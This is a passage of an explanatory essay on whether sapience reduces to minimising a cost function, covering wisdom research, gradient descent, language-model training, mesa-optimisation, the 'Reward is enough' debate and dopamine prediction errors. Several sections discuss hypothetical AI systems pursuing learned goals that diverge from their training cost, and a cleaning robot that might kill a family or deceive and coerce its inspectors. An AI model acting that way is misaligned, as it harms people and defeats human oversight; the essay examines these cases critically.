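# Whether sapience can be reduced to minimising a cost function

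## What sapience, a cost function and reduction mean

Sapience refers to the capacities that people associate with wisdom and higher thought, such as understanding, responsiveness to reasons, good judgement and a sense of one's own limits. A cost function is a rule that gives a system's performance a single number, where lower is better. Most modern artificial intelligence is made by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers, a little at a time, until the cost is low. Philosophers, psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers disagree about whether sapience reduces to that process. Some of the disagreement is about minds and machines, and some comes from the words themselves, because "sapience" overlaps with both intelligence and consciousness, and "reduces to" has at least three meanings.

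### Sapience, sentience and intelligence

Sapience is usually contrasted with sentience, the capacity to feel. Bostrom and Yudkowsky draw this contrast in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* while asking what would give a machine moral status. They define sentience roughly as the capacity for phenomenal experience, such as feeling pain and suffering, and sapience as a group of abilities that go with higher intelligence, among them awareness of oneself and acting in response to reasons. They describe a common view that many animals are sentient but only human beings are sapient, and add that human infants fail the criteria for sapience while great apes might have some of its elements. So it seems a creature can have some of the capacities that make up sapience without the rest. These definitions leave open whether anything could have all of them and feel nothing. The philosopher Robert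 Brandom uses "sapience" more strictly, for beings that can give reasons and answer for them.

Intelligence is closer in meaning to sapience. Bostrom and Yudkowsky take generality to be what distinguishes human intelligence. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human can learn to do either by watching them. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could not play checkers. A system that reached its goals in every domain would be fully intelligent in this sense, but its goals might not be worth reaching, and it might not recognise the limits of its own competence.

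Psychologists who study wisdom have tried to say what fills that gap. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues ask why solving a tricky integral or composing a beautiful sonnet strikes people as clever but not wise, and offer three invented characters for contrast. Willa, whose children are fighting over money, draws on her experience to explain why they should compromise now for the sake of their long-term relationship. Daphne, a world-class cardiologist, consults a junior colleague because he knows more about the patient's history. Ron, a political consultant, imagines that his candidate has already lost and works out what might have caused it. None of them has a formula for the right answer, and Johnson and colleagues think wisdom exists to handle such problems.

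Their account has two levels. The lower level consists of strategies for solving the problem itself: rules of thumb, analogies with past cases, and explicit calculation. These often conflict. For example, "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both good advice. The upper level is metacognition, the monitoring and steering of one's own thinking. People use it to seek out missing information, choose between conflicting strategies, and check whether the result is plausible. Daphne is a great cardiologist because of her lower-level skill, but her wisdom lies in noticing that this skill isn't enough for this patient.

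Other psychologists emphasise different aspects of wisdom. The Berlin Wisdom Model treats it as expertise in important and difficult matters of life, combined with sensitivity to context, uncertainty and the plurality of values. Balance Theory defines it as using one's abilities for the common good, which means balancing one's own interests against those of other people and society, over the short and long term. Johnson and colleagues find that the models converge on a cluster of metacognitive skills, but grant that most of the models also treat concern for others as central. *A Common Model is Essential for a Cumulative Science of Wisdom*, which defends a synthesis of many researchers' views, gives wisdom two components, metacognition and moral aspirations. On that model, a swindler who perfectly understood the limits of his own knowledge would still lack the moral component.

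*Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents* (Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the psychologists' lists don't merely reflect the tastes of one academic culture. Participants in 16 samples were given the setting of a hard choice with no clear answer. Each compared ten people, themselves included, on 19 characteristics such as thinking logically or caring for others' feelings, and then rated how wise each person was. Two dimensions accounted for the comparisons in every cultural region. Reflective orientation covered thinking before acting, controlling emotions and applying experience. Socio-emotional awareness covered attention to other people's feelings and perspectives, and recognising that one might be wrong. The people whom participants judged wisest scored high on both. The study measures what people call wise, which is weaker evidence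 about what wisdom is. The two dimensions also correlated strongly (0.69), and Rudnev and colleagues acknowledge that general approval of a person may explain part of that.

Six capacities recur across these accounts, or follow from them closely enough to make a workable list:

- understanding: grasping how and why things are so, well enough to explain them and to cope with an unfamiliar case
- responsiveness to reasons: changing a belief or a plan because some consideration counts against it
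- intellectual humility: recognising what one does not know, as Daphne does
- perspective-taking: working out how a situation looks to someone else, and using it
- balancing interests: weighing one's own claims, other people's and the long run, as Willa does for her children
- judging which goals to pursue, including whether to drop a goal one already has

This is a list, not a definition, and people who are strong on some items are often weak on others. Some items are also easier to measure than others. A researcher can check a forecaster's humility by comparing their confidence with the results, but to test whether someone has chosen the right goals, the researcher must already have a view about which goals are right.

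### Costs, rewards and gradient descent

The standard way to lower a cost is gradient descent, and a model with a single adjustable number is enough to show how it works. Call the number a weight, w. The model multiplies whatever it receives by w. Its one training example has the input 2 and the correct output 6, so its error is 2w − 6. Squaring the error makes misses in either direction count as bad, and gives the loss (another word for the cost):

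L(w) = (2w − 6)²

Gradient descent uses the slope of this curve, which is how fast the loss rises as w rises. Calculus gives the slope as 4(2w − 6). Each step subtracts the slope times a chosen step size from w. At w = 0 the slope is −24, so a step size of 0.1 raises w by 2.4. The next steps are smaller because the curve flattens towards the bottom.

| Updates made | w | Output (2w) | Loss | Slope |
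|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 36 | −24 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 1.44 | −4.8 |
| 2 | 2.88 | 5.76 | 0.058 | −0.96 |

The weight is closing in on 3, where the loss is zero. The procedure uses only the slope at the current point, not the fact that the answer is 3. The step size also matters. At 0.3, the first update would overshoot to 7.2 and raise the loss to about 71, and each later update would raise it further. Training a large neural network applies the same rule to billions of weights at once. The gradient is then a list of slopes, one for each weight, and the training program estimates it from a small batch of examples at every step.

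Some researchers speak of maximising a reward, a number that an agent receives for what happens, instead of minimising a cost. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, states all his results for a performance score that increases, and notes that replacing the score with its negative gives the results for a cost. Arguments that reward maximisation can or can't yield sapience therefore apply to cost minimisation too.

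### The costs behind a language model

Training a language model begins with next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Given the start of a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The cost is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5, 1.39 for 0.25 and 4.6 for 0.01, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. The cost of a passage is the sum of the costs of its tokens. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) writes the same objective with the sign reversed, as a sum of log probabilities for the model to maximise.

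*RLP* (2025) traces this objective to Claude Shannon's 1951 work and says it is still standard for the first and largest stage of training. It also credits the objective with producing structure that carries over to other tasks, from syntax to pragmatics. For example, to give "Canberra" a high probability after "the capital of Australia is", a model must have learned that fact in some form. But the loss measures how well the model predicts text, and only indirectly how well it represents the world. If most of the training pages named Sydney as the capital, the model with the lowest loss would give Sydney a higher probability than Canberra.

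A good predictor also doesn't automatically give good answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model at the end of this first stage, continuing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the 2009 calendar. The continuation is believable enough as web text, but nobody would choose it as a reply.

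Later training changes the objective. Lambert divides this training into three methods. Instruction tuning teaches the model the format of questions and replies and the basics of following instructions. The second method trains the model on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. In the usual version, the reward model's loss depends on the gap between the two scores. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, the same as for a coin toss, and 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by 2. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights to raise the expected score.

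The third method uses rewards that a program can check. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes the simplest case, in mathematics or code, where the reward is 1 if the model's answer matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise. A model that solves a problem in three attempts out of ten has an expected reward of 0.3 on that problem, and training raises this figure. Models trained this way usually write out their reasoning before they answer.

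The first stage of training scores a model on every token against text that a person wrote. A reward is instead a judgement of the model's own output, with no text to match. Lambert describes the reward model as a noisy proxy for the true objective, so its judgement can differ from what its designers care about. Johnson and colleagues worry that typical training defines the loss over outputs and not over the reasoning behind them, so an answer may please a human judge for the wrong reasons. Both worries apply to the capacities listed above. For example, raters may well reward a humble answer, but they are rewarding the answer and not the reasoning that produced it.

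### Three claims inside one word

When physicists reduce the temperature of a gas to the average kinetic energy of its molecules, they say what temperature is. A potter who says that the heat of the kiln makes a pot hard is explaining what caused the hardness, which remains after the pot cools. The claim that sapience reduces to minimising a cost function can be meant in either of these ways, or in a third.

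The *origin claim* is that minimising a cost can produce a sapient system. Bostrom and Yudkowsky defend a similar principle about moral status, that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same status, however they came into existence. If that is right, it is hard to see why being produced by cost minimisation should by itself disqualify a system from sapience. This doesn't show that any such system will be sapient.

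The *identity claim* is that being sapient consists in minimising some cost. If any cost is allowed, the claim is empty. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that even a bottle cap maximises an objective of a sort, one that awards 1 for behaving exactly as the cap behaves and 0 for anything else. We learn nothing about a system from a cost invented afterwards to fit whatever it does. The identity claim becomes interesting only when its defender names the cost in advance, so that some possible behaviour would count as failing to minimise it.

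Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish what a process shapes a thing to do from what the thing itself pursues, if anything, which keeps the origin and identity claims apart. A designer optimised the bottle cap to keep water in, but the cap optimises for nothing, because it doesn't search through possibilities for the ones that score well. For a trained AI system, the cost is what training shapes it to minimise, and the learned goal is what it pursues.

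The *explanation claim* is that knowing the cost function is enough to explain what a sapient system does and why. This is stronger than the claim that knowing how developers trained a system helps us understand it, which few people would deny.

One can hold any of these claims without the others. Functionalists, who define mental states by what those states do, can accept the origin claim and hold that sapience consists in the organisation that training builds. Someone else could hold that sapience consists in minimising a certain cost function but doubt that any practical training process will achieve it.

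### Natural selection as a test case

There is one known process that produced sapient beings by something like optimisation, and it separates the claims rather well. The likeness to machine learning is more than a figure of speech. Frank shows that a single equation covers both:

change in the traits or weights = Mf + b + ξ

Here f is the force, usually the slope of performance, and M rescales it. The term b covers momentum and similar biases, and ξ is random noise. In the one-weight model above, M is the step size 0.1 and f is 24, so the first move is their product, 2.4. In a population of organisms, M measures how much the traits vary and vary together, and f measures how strongly reproductive success depends on each trait. If a population has no genetic variation in some direction, selection can't move it that way, however great the advantage would be. Frank says the equation is a way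 of dividing up change, not an empirical hypothesis. It justifies comparing one step of selection with one step of training, but it can't be used to infer what sort of creature the steps will produce.

Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution as their example. To a first approximation, they write, selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, roughly success in passing on one's genes, both directly and through relatives. Most organisms don't pursue this or any other goal. A plant, for example, carries out routines that selection has already filtered. Humans do pursue goals, and in doing so they have done things new in their evolutionary history, such as building computers. But most people's goal is not to spread their genes. Hubinger and colleagues mention the decision not to have children as a possible example.

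That decision is now common enough to show up in world statistics. PRB's *Beyond the Headlines* puts the global average at 2.2 births per woman, down from about 4 50 years ago, with two-thirds of people living in countries below the replacement level of 2.1. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), think humanity as a whole is likely below replacement as of 2026. Both estimates are close to replacement level, and the comparison with training doesn't depend on whether the true figure is above or below it.

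Low birth rates alone don't show that people fail to maximise fitness, because two well-educated children might leave more great-grandchildren than six poor ones. According to the Royal Society's *Small family size increases the wealth of descendants but reduces evolutionary success* (2012), Anna Goodman and colleagues tested this with records of 14,000 people born in Sweden in the early 1900s and all their descendants. Smaller families went with better school marks, more university places and higher incomes, and the advantage reached the great-grandchildren. But beyond the first generation, small family size had either no effect on reproductive success or, if anything, a negative one. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* also concludes from multigenerational studies that modern low fertility is unlikely to maximise fitness, and suggests that the mechanisms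 that govern fertility have not caught up with modern conditions.

The lag is compatible with the explanation claim, because if human motives served fitness well enough in the surroundings that shaped them, selection does explain them, even though the surroundings have since changed. But such a change can also make a learned goal stop matching the cost that shaped it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn identical scores throughout training, so an observer could not tell from the score which goal the agent had learned. If the agent is then placed among blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it may head for the red objects.

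The origin claim holds in this case, since a process without foresight, sensitive only to reproductive success, did produce creatures who take advice, see another side of a quarrel and change their minds for good reasons. The identity claim fails for this particular cost function, because a woman who thinks it over and decides against having children is no less sapient for it. Fitness explains why people have sexual desire and a taste for sugar, but predicting that families would shrink in a rich country requires knowing what people came to care about.

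Hubinger and colleagues call the analogy evocative and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. There is good reason for caution, since fitness depends on rivals and surroundings that keep changing, and so is less well defined than a loss that an engineer writes down once. It is also weak evidence that gradient descent on text will produce wise creatures that selection did so over a very long time. And the case against identity applies only to fitness. Someone who thinks that sapience consists in minimising a cost can reply that people do minimise one, which evolution built into their brains and which was never a count of offspring, and birth rates can't refute that reply.

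## The view that maximising reward is enough

If people do minimise some inner cost, a bolder claim is that all their intelligence comes from minimising it. In *Reward is enough*, four researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, make roughly that claim in terms of reward (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021). They suggest that natural selection may explain a newborn baby's brain, and that the baby then develops an adult's abilities by learning, through trial and error, to maximise its own reward signal. They think machines could do the same with other rewards. Their argument is about intelligence, not sapience, so how much of the working list it covers is a separate question.

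### Agent, environment and reward

Silver and colleagues divide the world in two. The agent is whatever makes the decisions, and the environment is everything else, including the agent's own body and any other agents. At each step t the agent receives an observation O and chooses an action A:

Aₜ = α(Hₜ), where Hₜ = O₁, A₁, …, Oₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, Oₜ

H is the agent's history so far, and α is the rule that turns a history into an action. The environment then produces the next observation, partly by chance. Each step also brings a reward, which measures immediate progress towards a goal. The agent's task is to maximise its cumulative reward, which may be a plain sum over a fixed number of steps, an average per step, or a discounted sum, in which later rewards count for less.

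Suppose a squirrel can eat a nut now for a reward of 1, or bury it and eat it ten steps later, when hunger will make the reward 3. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the buried nut is worth 3 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 1.05, so the squirrel should bury it. If the multiplier is 0.8, the buried nut is worth about 0.32, so the squirrel should eat it now. Maximising discounted reward can therefore lead the squirrel to save food without a separate rule in favour of saving.

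Silver and colleagues hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise the reward an agent gets from its environment. They intend this to be a much stronger claim than that a designer can get almost any behaviour by rewarding it directly, for example by rewarding every grammatical sentence. Under their hypothesis, an agent rewarded for something else, such as getting food, would learn grammar without being rewarded for it. They also distinguish their hypothesis, which concerns the abilities that come from pursuing any one goal, from the reward hypothesis that a single numerical signal can express any goal.

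"Reward is enough" also conjectures that a powerful agent learning by trial and error in a complex enough environment would develop general intelligence in practice. The paper gives no guarantee of how much experience the agent would need. The conjecture is an origin claim, while the paper's hypothesis is closer to the explanation claim. The paper also comes near to the identity claim, at least for intelligence, because it takes intelligence to be a flexible ability to achieve goals and represents goals by rewards.

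### Squirrels, kitchen robots and pebbles

The main argument is that the natural world is too complicated for an agent to score well in it without many different abilities. A squirrel that minimises its hunger needs perception to pick out good nuts, motor control to collect them, planning to choose where to hide them and memory to find them again. It also needs social intelligence to bluff about its hiding places so that its nuts aren't stolen. Silver and colleagues' second example is a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. It must tell clean utensils from dirty ones and remember where they go. It also needs language to predict future messes from conversation, and social intelligence to encourage young children to make less mess.

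The choice of reward may hardly matter. An agent that got +1 for every round pebble it collected might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, quarry new pebbles, and eventually set up a company to collect them. Silver and colleagues' best working example is AlphaZero. When it played Go, its reward was 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and struggled to fit the parts together. AlphaZero learned all of these skills together, developed some new openings, and tended to play safe when ahead.

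"Reward is enough" accepts that much knowledge is innate. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it can learn about lions, so evolution has to supply that knowledge. But a human child may be born in the Arctic or in Africa and may face polar bears, locusts or war. The child must learn, because no brain could hold in advance all the knowledge needed for every possible life.

On this view, social intelligence also comes from maximising reward. Other agents are part of the environment, and an agent that can predict and influence them will usually collect more reward. If it can't tell what strategy a stranger is following, it should hedge. If its rivals are learning too, it may have to act partly at random so that they can't exploit it. Silver and colleagues acknowledge how much researchers had achieved in language by predicting text, but doubt that this is sufficient, because speech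 has consequences. For example, a salesperson learns which words sell, and people can avoid harm by understanding "danger" or get food by negotiating for it.

Two of the six capacities on the working list have weak counterparts in Silver and colleagues' account. Knowledge, which they define as information inside the agent, covers part of understanding but need not include a grasp of why things are so. Predicting other agents is a kind of perspective-taking, but a swindler can be very good at it. They don't discuss responsiveness to reasons, intellectual humility, balancing interests or judging goals. They mention reasoning only in a list of further abilities that they encourage readers to consider for themselves.

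The argument in "Reward is enough" extends more easily to some parts of sapience than to others. Reward could plausibly teach humility, since a squirrel that is too sure where it buried its nuts will dig in the wrong places and go hungry. A reward can also combine several people's interests, but somebody has to choose the weights. Judging goals is harder still. An agent can learn to give up on an empty tree, which was only a means to food, but it can't learn from experience that the reward itself is a bad goal, because the reward defines what counts as doing well.

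### The era of experience

By 2025, the most prominent AI systems were language models, which had learned mainly from human writing. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitating people limits what such systems can achieve, and propose agents that learn throughout their lifetimes from the results of their own actions. They cite AlphaProof, a program that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs, generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

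The rewards would change too. An expert who approves a cake recipe after reading it is judging it before the cake is baked. Someone who eats the cake can report whether it was tasty, and Silver and Sutton call that a grounded reward because it measures the action's result. An agent that learns only from experts' approval can't discover a better recipe that the experts underrate.

Silver and Sutton apply the same thought to reasoning. An agent trained on human thinking from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago by Newtonian mechanics. People got past each stage by experiment. This is the closest they come to responsiveness to reasons, and it is a fair account of how a consideration can overturn a belief about the physical world. It covers less of practical reasoning. Measurements of carbon dioxide can show that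 a plan to cut emissions is failing, but they can't show how much hardship the plan would justify.

Silver and Sutton are more cautious about the original hypothesis, writing that "there is an argument" that one grounded signal could be sufficient for broad intelligence. They also concede that a single fixed signal doesn't look like what people want from a general assistant. They suggest letting a neural network compute the reward from the user's stated goal. If the goal is to get fitter, for example, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The network would adjust over time based on the user's satisfaction. They add that one may still regard the user's feedback as the agent's single overall reward.

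Sutton and Silver have since started companies to pursue learning from experience. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton has left John Carmack's company Keen. Silver has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, according to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026).

Sutton is a well-known sceptic about language models. In the interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *Richard Sutton*, he says that language models have no model of the world and only mimic people who do. He also denies that next-token prediction is a goal, because a system that predicts tokens doesn't influence them. Patel objects that a model that won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad seems to have the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton makes a large concession by allowing that such systems can have the goal of finding a proof. But he says that mathematics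 is about computing consequences, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of acting in the physical world. Developers now routinely follow next-token prediction with training on rewards, so the complaint that there is no goal fits the first stage of training better than the finished model.

By 2026 Sutton's emphasis had shifted a little. On Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls language models an amazing scientific breakthrough, but estimates that fluent language is "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". His main concern is that their weights stop changing once people start to use them. His co-founder Javed cites the coding tool Cursor as an exception, because its makers update its autocomplete model with data from many users at once.

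Sutton's current design partly supplies the missing capacities. *Turing Award Winner Richard Sutton* (Hu Hanyan, 2026) reports a talk in which he said that an agent should set its own subproblems and use a proper model of the world to answer questions like "If I take this job, will I be happy?" He admitted that nobody can build the design yet. In Jin Yezi's interview *A Conversation with Sutton* (2026), he describes a baby who plays with a toy until there is nothing more to learn from it, then moves on. He proposes progress in learning as an internal reward. Such an agent would choose its subgoals and be curious. But when Patel asked what the reward should be, Sutton called it "arbitrary" and gave the examples of winning for a chess player and perhaps nuts for a squirrel.

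### Is the argument circular?

The psychologist and AI researcher Herbert Roitblat thinks the 2021 hypothesis explains nothing. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, he calls it circular and so vague that it is almost meaningless. Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure that achievement by reward, and then explain intelligence as the result of maximising reward. Roitblat compares this to the doctor in Molière's play who explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

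The charge holds for intelligence in general, if the word just means success at getting reward, but not for particular abilities. Memory is defined without reference to reward, and a squirrel in a forest where nuts fell all year could feed itself without remembering any hiding places. The claim that a squirrel in a particular forest needs memory could therefore be false. The same is true of the capacities on the working list, since none of them is defined as getting reward.

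A more serious objection is that the hypothesis is vague. Silver and colleagues don't say how rich an environment has to be, and their hypothesis concerns agents that are good at maximising reward, perhaps by algorithms nobody has discovered. If an agent never develops language, a defender can say its world was too simple or it wasn't a good enough agent. The conjecture about learning in practice is easier to test, because repeated failures by capable agents to develop the expected abilities in rich environments would count against it.

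Roitblat also argues that reward can only select among options that something else has supplied. A mouse thrown into a cave does not learn to fly and navigate by sonar. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, a way of representing the board and a method for searching through possible moves, and had it play against itself. It never had to discover that it was playing a game or which actions were allowed. A reader replied under the TechTalks article that nobody in this debate thinks the brain starts out blank. Survival and reproduction, which are rewards in a broad sense, shaped the mechanisms that animals are born with. Silver and colleagues allow for innate knowledge, as their gazelle example shows, so this part of the objection doesn't apply to their hypothesis, but it does weaken AlphaZero as evidence. Sutton himself told Sequoia Capital that games are a special case because "we know how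 the moves work", and that the field still lacks agents that learn a model of the world and then plan with it.

### The robot that removes the children

In *Reward is not enough*, Vacslav Glukhov (2022), an AI researcher at JPMorgan, disputes Silver and colleagues' claim that a kitchen robot's behaviour must yield all the abilities they list if it maximises cleanliness. The robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying every source of mess, including the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. To prevent this, a designer must add rules, and the more the robot can do, the more rules it needs. It can't learn by trial and error that killing is wrong, because its first error would kill someone. When the family gains a pet or a child, somebody must check that the old rules still work.

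This example is a weaker objection to a theory of intelligence than it seems, because getting rid of a family without being caught would take a good deal of perception, planning and social skill. Silver and colleagues also note that the robot's reward might come from occasional human inspection, so a robot that killed its inspectors would stop receiving reward, though a cleverer one might deceive or coerce them. The example does refute the idea that the reward by itself selects the kindly form of social intelligence that coaxes children to be tidy.

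Silver and Sutton also discuss a machine that turns everything into paperclips. They reply that people could change its reward when they see signs of trouble, long before the paperclips use up the Earth, much as they change a target at work when they notice colleagues gaming it. Silver and Sutton say that this does not guarantee perfect alignment. It works best for harms that build up slowly and visibly, which a child's death does not. The reply also concedes much of Glukhov's point. If people must watch the robot and decide when its reward has gone wrong, then they are the ones balancing interests and judging goals, and the robot's maximising is not enough to do either.

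### Behaviourism again?

Behaviourism, the school of psychology whose best-known figure was B. F. Skinner, explained what people and animals do by their history of stimuli and reinforcement. Glukhov thinks *Reward is enough* is a narrower version of behaviourism, with states in place of stimuli, actions in place of responses, and reward in place of reinforcement. Roitblat makes the same comparison and recalls Noam Chomsky's attack on Skinner's account of language. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner must suppose that the person was once rewarded for saying that word in response to some feature of the painting. But the person might equally have said "crooked", or suggested lunch, and Skinner could not point to a feature that would have predicted the response.

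Silver and colleagues respond briefly that their agents, unlike Skinner's subjects, can construct and use internal states. Glukhov replies that Skinner never denied that organisms have inner states. Skinner only regarded them as by-products of the organism's history and genes, and held that they did not themselves explain its behaviour.

A reinforcement learning agent's inner states affect how it learns and acts. One example is the value function, the agent's running estimate of how much reward is still to come. Suppose a chess program with AlphaZero's reward estimates that it will score 0.1, then captures a knight and raises its estimate to 0.4. The rise of 0.3 reinforces the capture long before the game ends. Another example is the agent's model of the world, its beliefs about what will follow from each action. Sutton told Patel that the agent learns this model mostly from watching what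 happens and not from reward, which he called "a small, crucial part" of the model. Two agents with the same reward but different models will act differently, so predicting what either will do requires examining its inner states.

So Sutton's theory of the agent is not behaviourism. But *Reward is enough* deliberately leaves aside the nature of the agent, and an explanation based only on the reward and the environment is open to Chomsky's complaint. It could account for why a gallery visitor can talk about paintings, but not for why she said "Dutch".

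### Driving an ability and explaining it

Reward could drive an ability if agents with the ability collect more reward than agents without it, and some process can find the agents with it. Whether gradient descent would find them is a separate question. Reward explains the ability only if we can work out from the reward why the agent has the ability or what the agent will do with it.

Silver and colleagues offer an explanation of the first sort. They argue that training a system to tell crocodiles from logs specifies what the ability is, while an animal's interest in not being eaten explains why it has that ability. Biologists explain hearts and eyes in much the same way. The risk is assuming that every ability has such an explanation. Roitblat borrows a warning from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, who pointed to the decorated triangular spaces between the arches of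 St Mark's in Venice. These spaces are a by-product of building with arches, though they look designed for their mosaics. A taste for philosophy might likewise be a side effect of abilities that were useful in other ways.

Glukhov's best cases are people who persist in something that brings them little or no reward. He says that the typical innovator can expect a negligible or perhaps slightly negative reward, while most of the gain goes to society. A defender of reward maximisation can count a sense of calling as part of the innovator's reward. If the only evidence for the calling is that she kept going, the defender has invented an objective to fit the behaviour, as in the bottle cap example. If researchers could measure her satisfaction separately, the explanation could be tested and might turn out to be wrong.

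He also doubts that reward can account for rules and commitments, since breaking a rule is often profitable. Reward can explain more of this than he allows. A shopkeeper who cheats loses customers, so reward could well drive honesty in a town where people talk. But suppose the same shopkeeper finds a wallet in a foreign city, with nobody watching, and posts it back to its owner. She returns it because she is honest, though past rewards may explain how she became so. Someone who knew only what she had been rewarded for might have predicted that she would keep the money.

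The pebble example widens the gap between the origin claim and the explanation claim. If almost any reward would produce much the same abilities in a rich enough world, the origin claim is easier to believe, because nobody has to find the one right reward, but the explanation claim is harder to believe. Knowing that an agent collects pebbles or cleans kitchens would tell us little about why it can plan and talk, since it would have needed to do both whatever its reward. Nor could we always predict from the reward how the agent will use those abilities. A robot that coaxes the children into tidiness and a robot that gets rid of them could both have learned from the same score for a clean kitchen.

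## The view that human brains already minimise a cost

If people are sapient and their brains work by minimising a cost, the identity claim gains support. Some neuroscientists think brains do work this way, but they disagree about what the cost is. One group argues that brains minimise many costs, which vary with brain region and age. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, argues for a single quantity, free energy, which he thinks covers both perception and action. Experiments can count against the many-costs view because it depends on what mechanisms brains contain. Critics of the free-energy view doubt that any observation could count against it.

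### Many costs in one brain

In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) propose that brains optimise cost functions, and that these functions differ between regions and change as the animal develops. One region might reduce errors in movement, for example, while another reduces surprise in what the eyes see. They also propose that this optimisation happens within a structure already suited to the problems the animal has to solve.

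Children get little direct instruction, and Marblestone and colleagues suggest that evolution instead supplies a sequence of cost functions that leads from one skill to the next. A brain region that recognises faces might begin with a crude rule, such as detecting two dots above a line, and later learn to read expressions using signals from regions that process social reward. A duckling first memorises what its parent looks like, then uses that memory to set goals that help it learn to forage.

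Marblestone and colleagues know that calling the brain an optimiser could be as empty as the bottle cap's objective, since physicists describe even the laws of nature as minimising a quantity called action. So they make two more definite claims, either of which could be false. The first is that the brain has powerful mechanisms for determining how each neuron should change to improve an overall result. The second is that it also has mechanisms that specify which costs to use, and that evolution has matched these costs to the animal's needs. They call the brain an optimisation machine only "at least in part", since some circuits may need hardly any learning.

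### Dopamine and reward prediction errors

The best-known evidence for a teaching signal in the brain comes from dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release to influence others. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the idea to experiments on rats by the psychologist Leon Kamin. Suppose a rat has learned that a tone predicts food. If a light then comes on with the tone, the rat learns little about the light, because the tone already predicts the food. Psychologists call this blocking and concluded from it that animals learn when their predictions fail.

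In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto built this idea into an algorithm, temporal difference learning. Its reward prediction error compares what the agent expected with what it got:

error = reward now + discounted value of the next situation − value expected

If a monkey expects juice worth 1 at the end of a trial, with no further reward to come, its prediction error is 0 when the juice arrives and −1 when it doesn't. If the juice comes as a complete surprise, the error is +1. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons they recorded in macaques followed this pattern, firing more at an unexpected reward, less when an expected reward failed to come, and no differently when the reward was fully expected. Later experiments tested whether dopamine activity causes learning. Steinberg and colleagues used light to stimulate dopamine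 neurons in rats, and the rats then learned about a cue that blocking would otherwise have prevented them from learning about.

An animal that learns from these errors is reducing a cost in the ordinary sense, because its forecasts get better. But the errors measure how wrong its forecasts were, not how well the animal is doing. A caged monkey that gets no juice and expects none has an error of zero. To live well, an animal must also use its forecasts to choose better actions.

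Researchers have also found dopamine signals that don't fit the standard model. Some dopamine neurons don't signal reward prediction errors. In one region, dopamine release climbs as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, though small changes to the model can account for that. Dopamine signals during learning without any reward are harder to explain. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine in rats learning that one neutral cue predicted another. Dopamine release tracked the rats' errors in predicting the second cue and, in a later stage, their errors in predicting reward. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field is probably moving to a new paradigm, which will either improve the temporal difference model considerably or abandon it.

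These exceptions count against the idea that dopamine is the brain's version of the single reward in "Reward is enough". They fit the many-costs view better, because errors in predicting one neutral cue from another are a separate cost from errors in predicting food.

### How a brain could compute gradients

Dopamine reaches large groups of neurons at once, so it can't by itself determine which synapses, the connections between neurons, should change and in which direction. Neuroscientists call this the credit assignment problem. The simplest solution that Marblestone and colleagues describe is to alter one synapse slightly, keep the change if the cost falls, reverse it if not, and go on to the next synapse. This would take far too long in a brain with trillions of synapses. Altering all of them together gives a very noisy result, because each synapse's effect is hard to distinguish from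 the others'.

Artificial networks use backpropagation, which calculates the slope for every weight by working backwards from the output. A second weight added to the one-weight model shows why this is hard for a brain. The output is now w₂ × w₁ × input, and the slope of the squared error with respect to w₁ is:

2 × error × w₂ × input

Let the input be 2, the correct output 6, and w₁ = 1. If w₂ is 2, the output is 4, the slope of the cost with respect to w₁ is −16, and w₁ should rise. If w₂ is −2, the output is −4, the slope is 80, and w₁ should fall. The output is too low in both cases, but the right change to w₁ depends on w₂, a weight elsewhere in the network.

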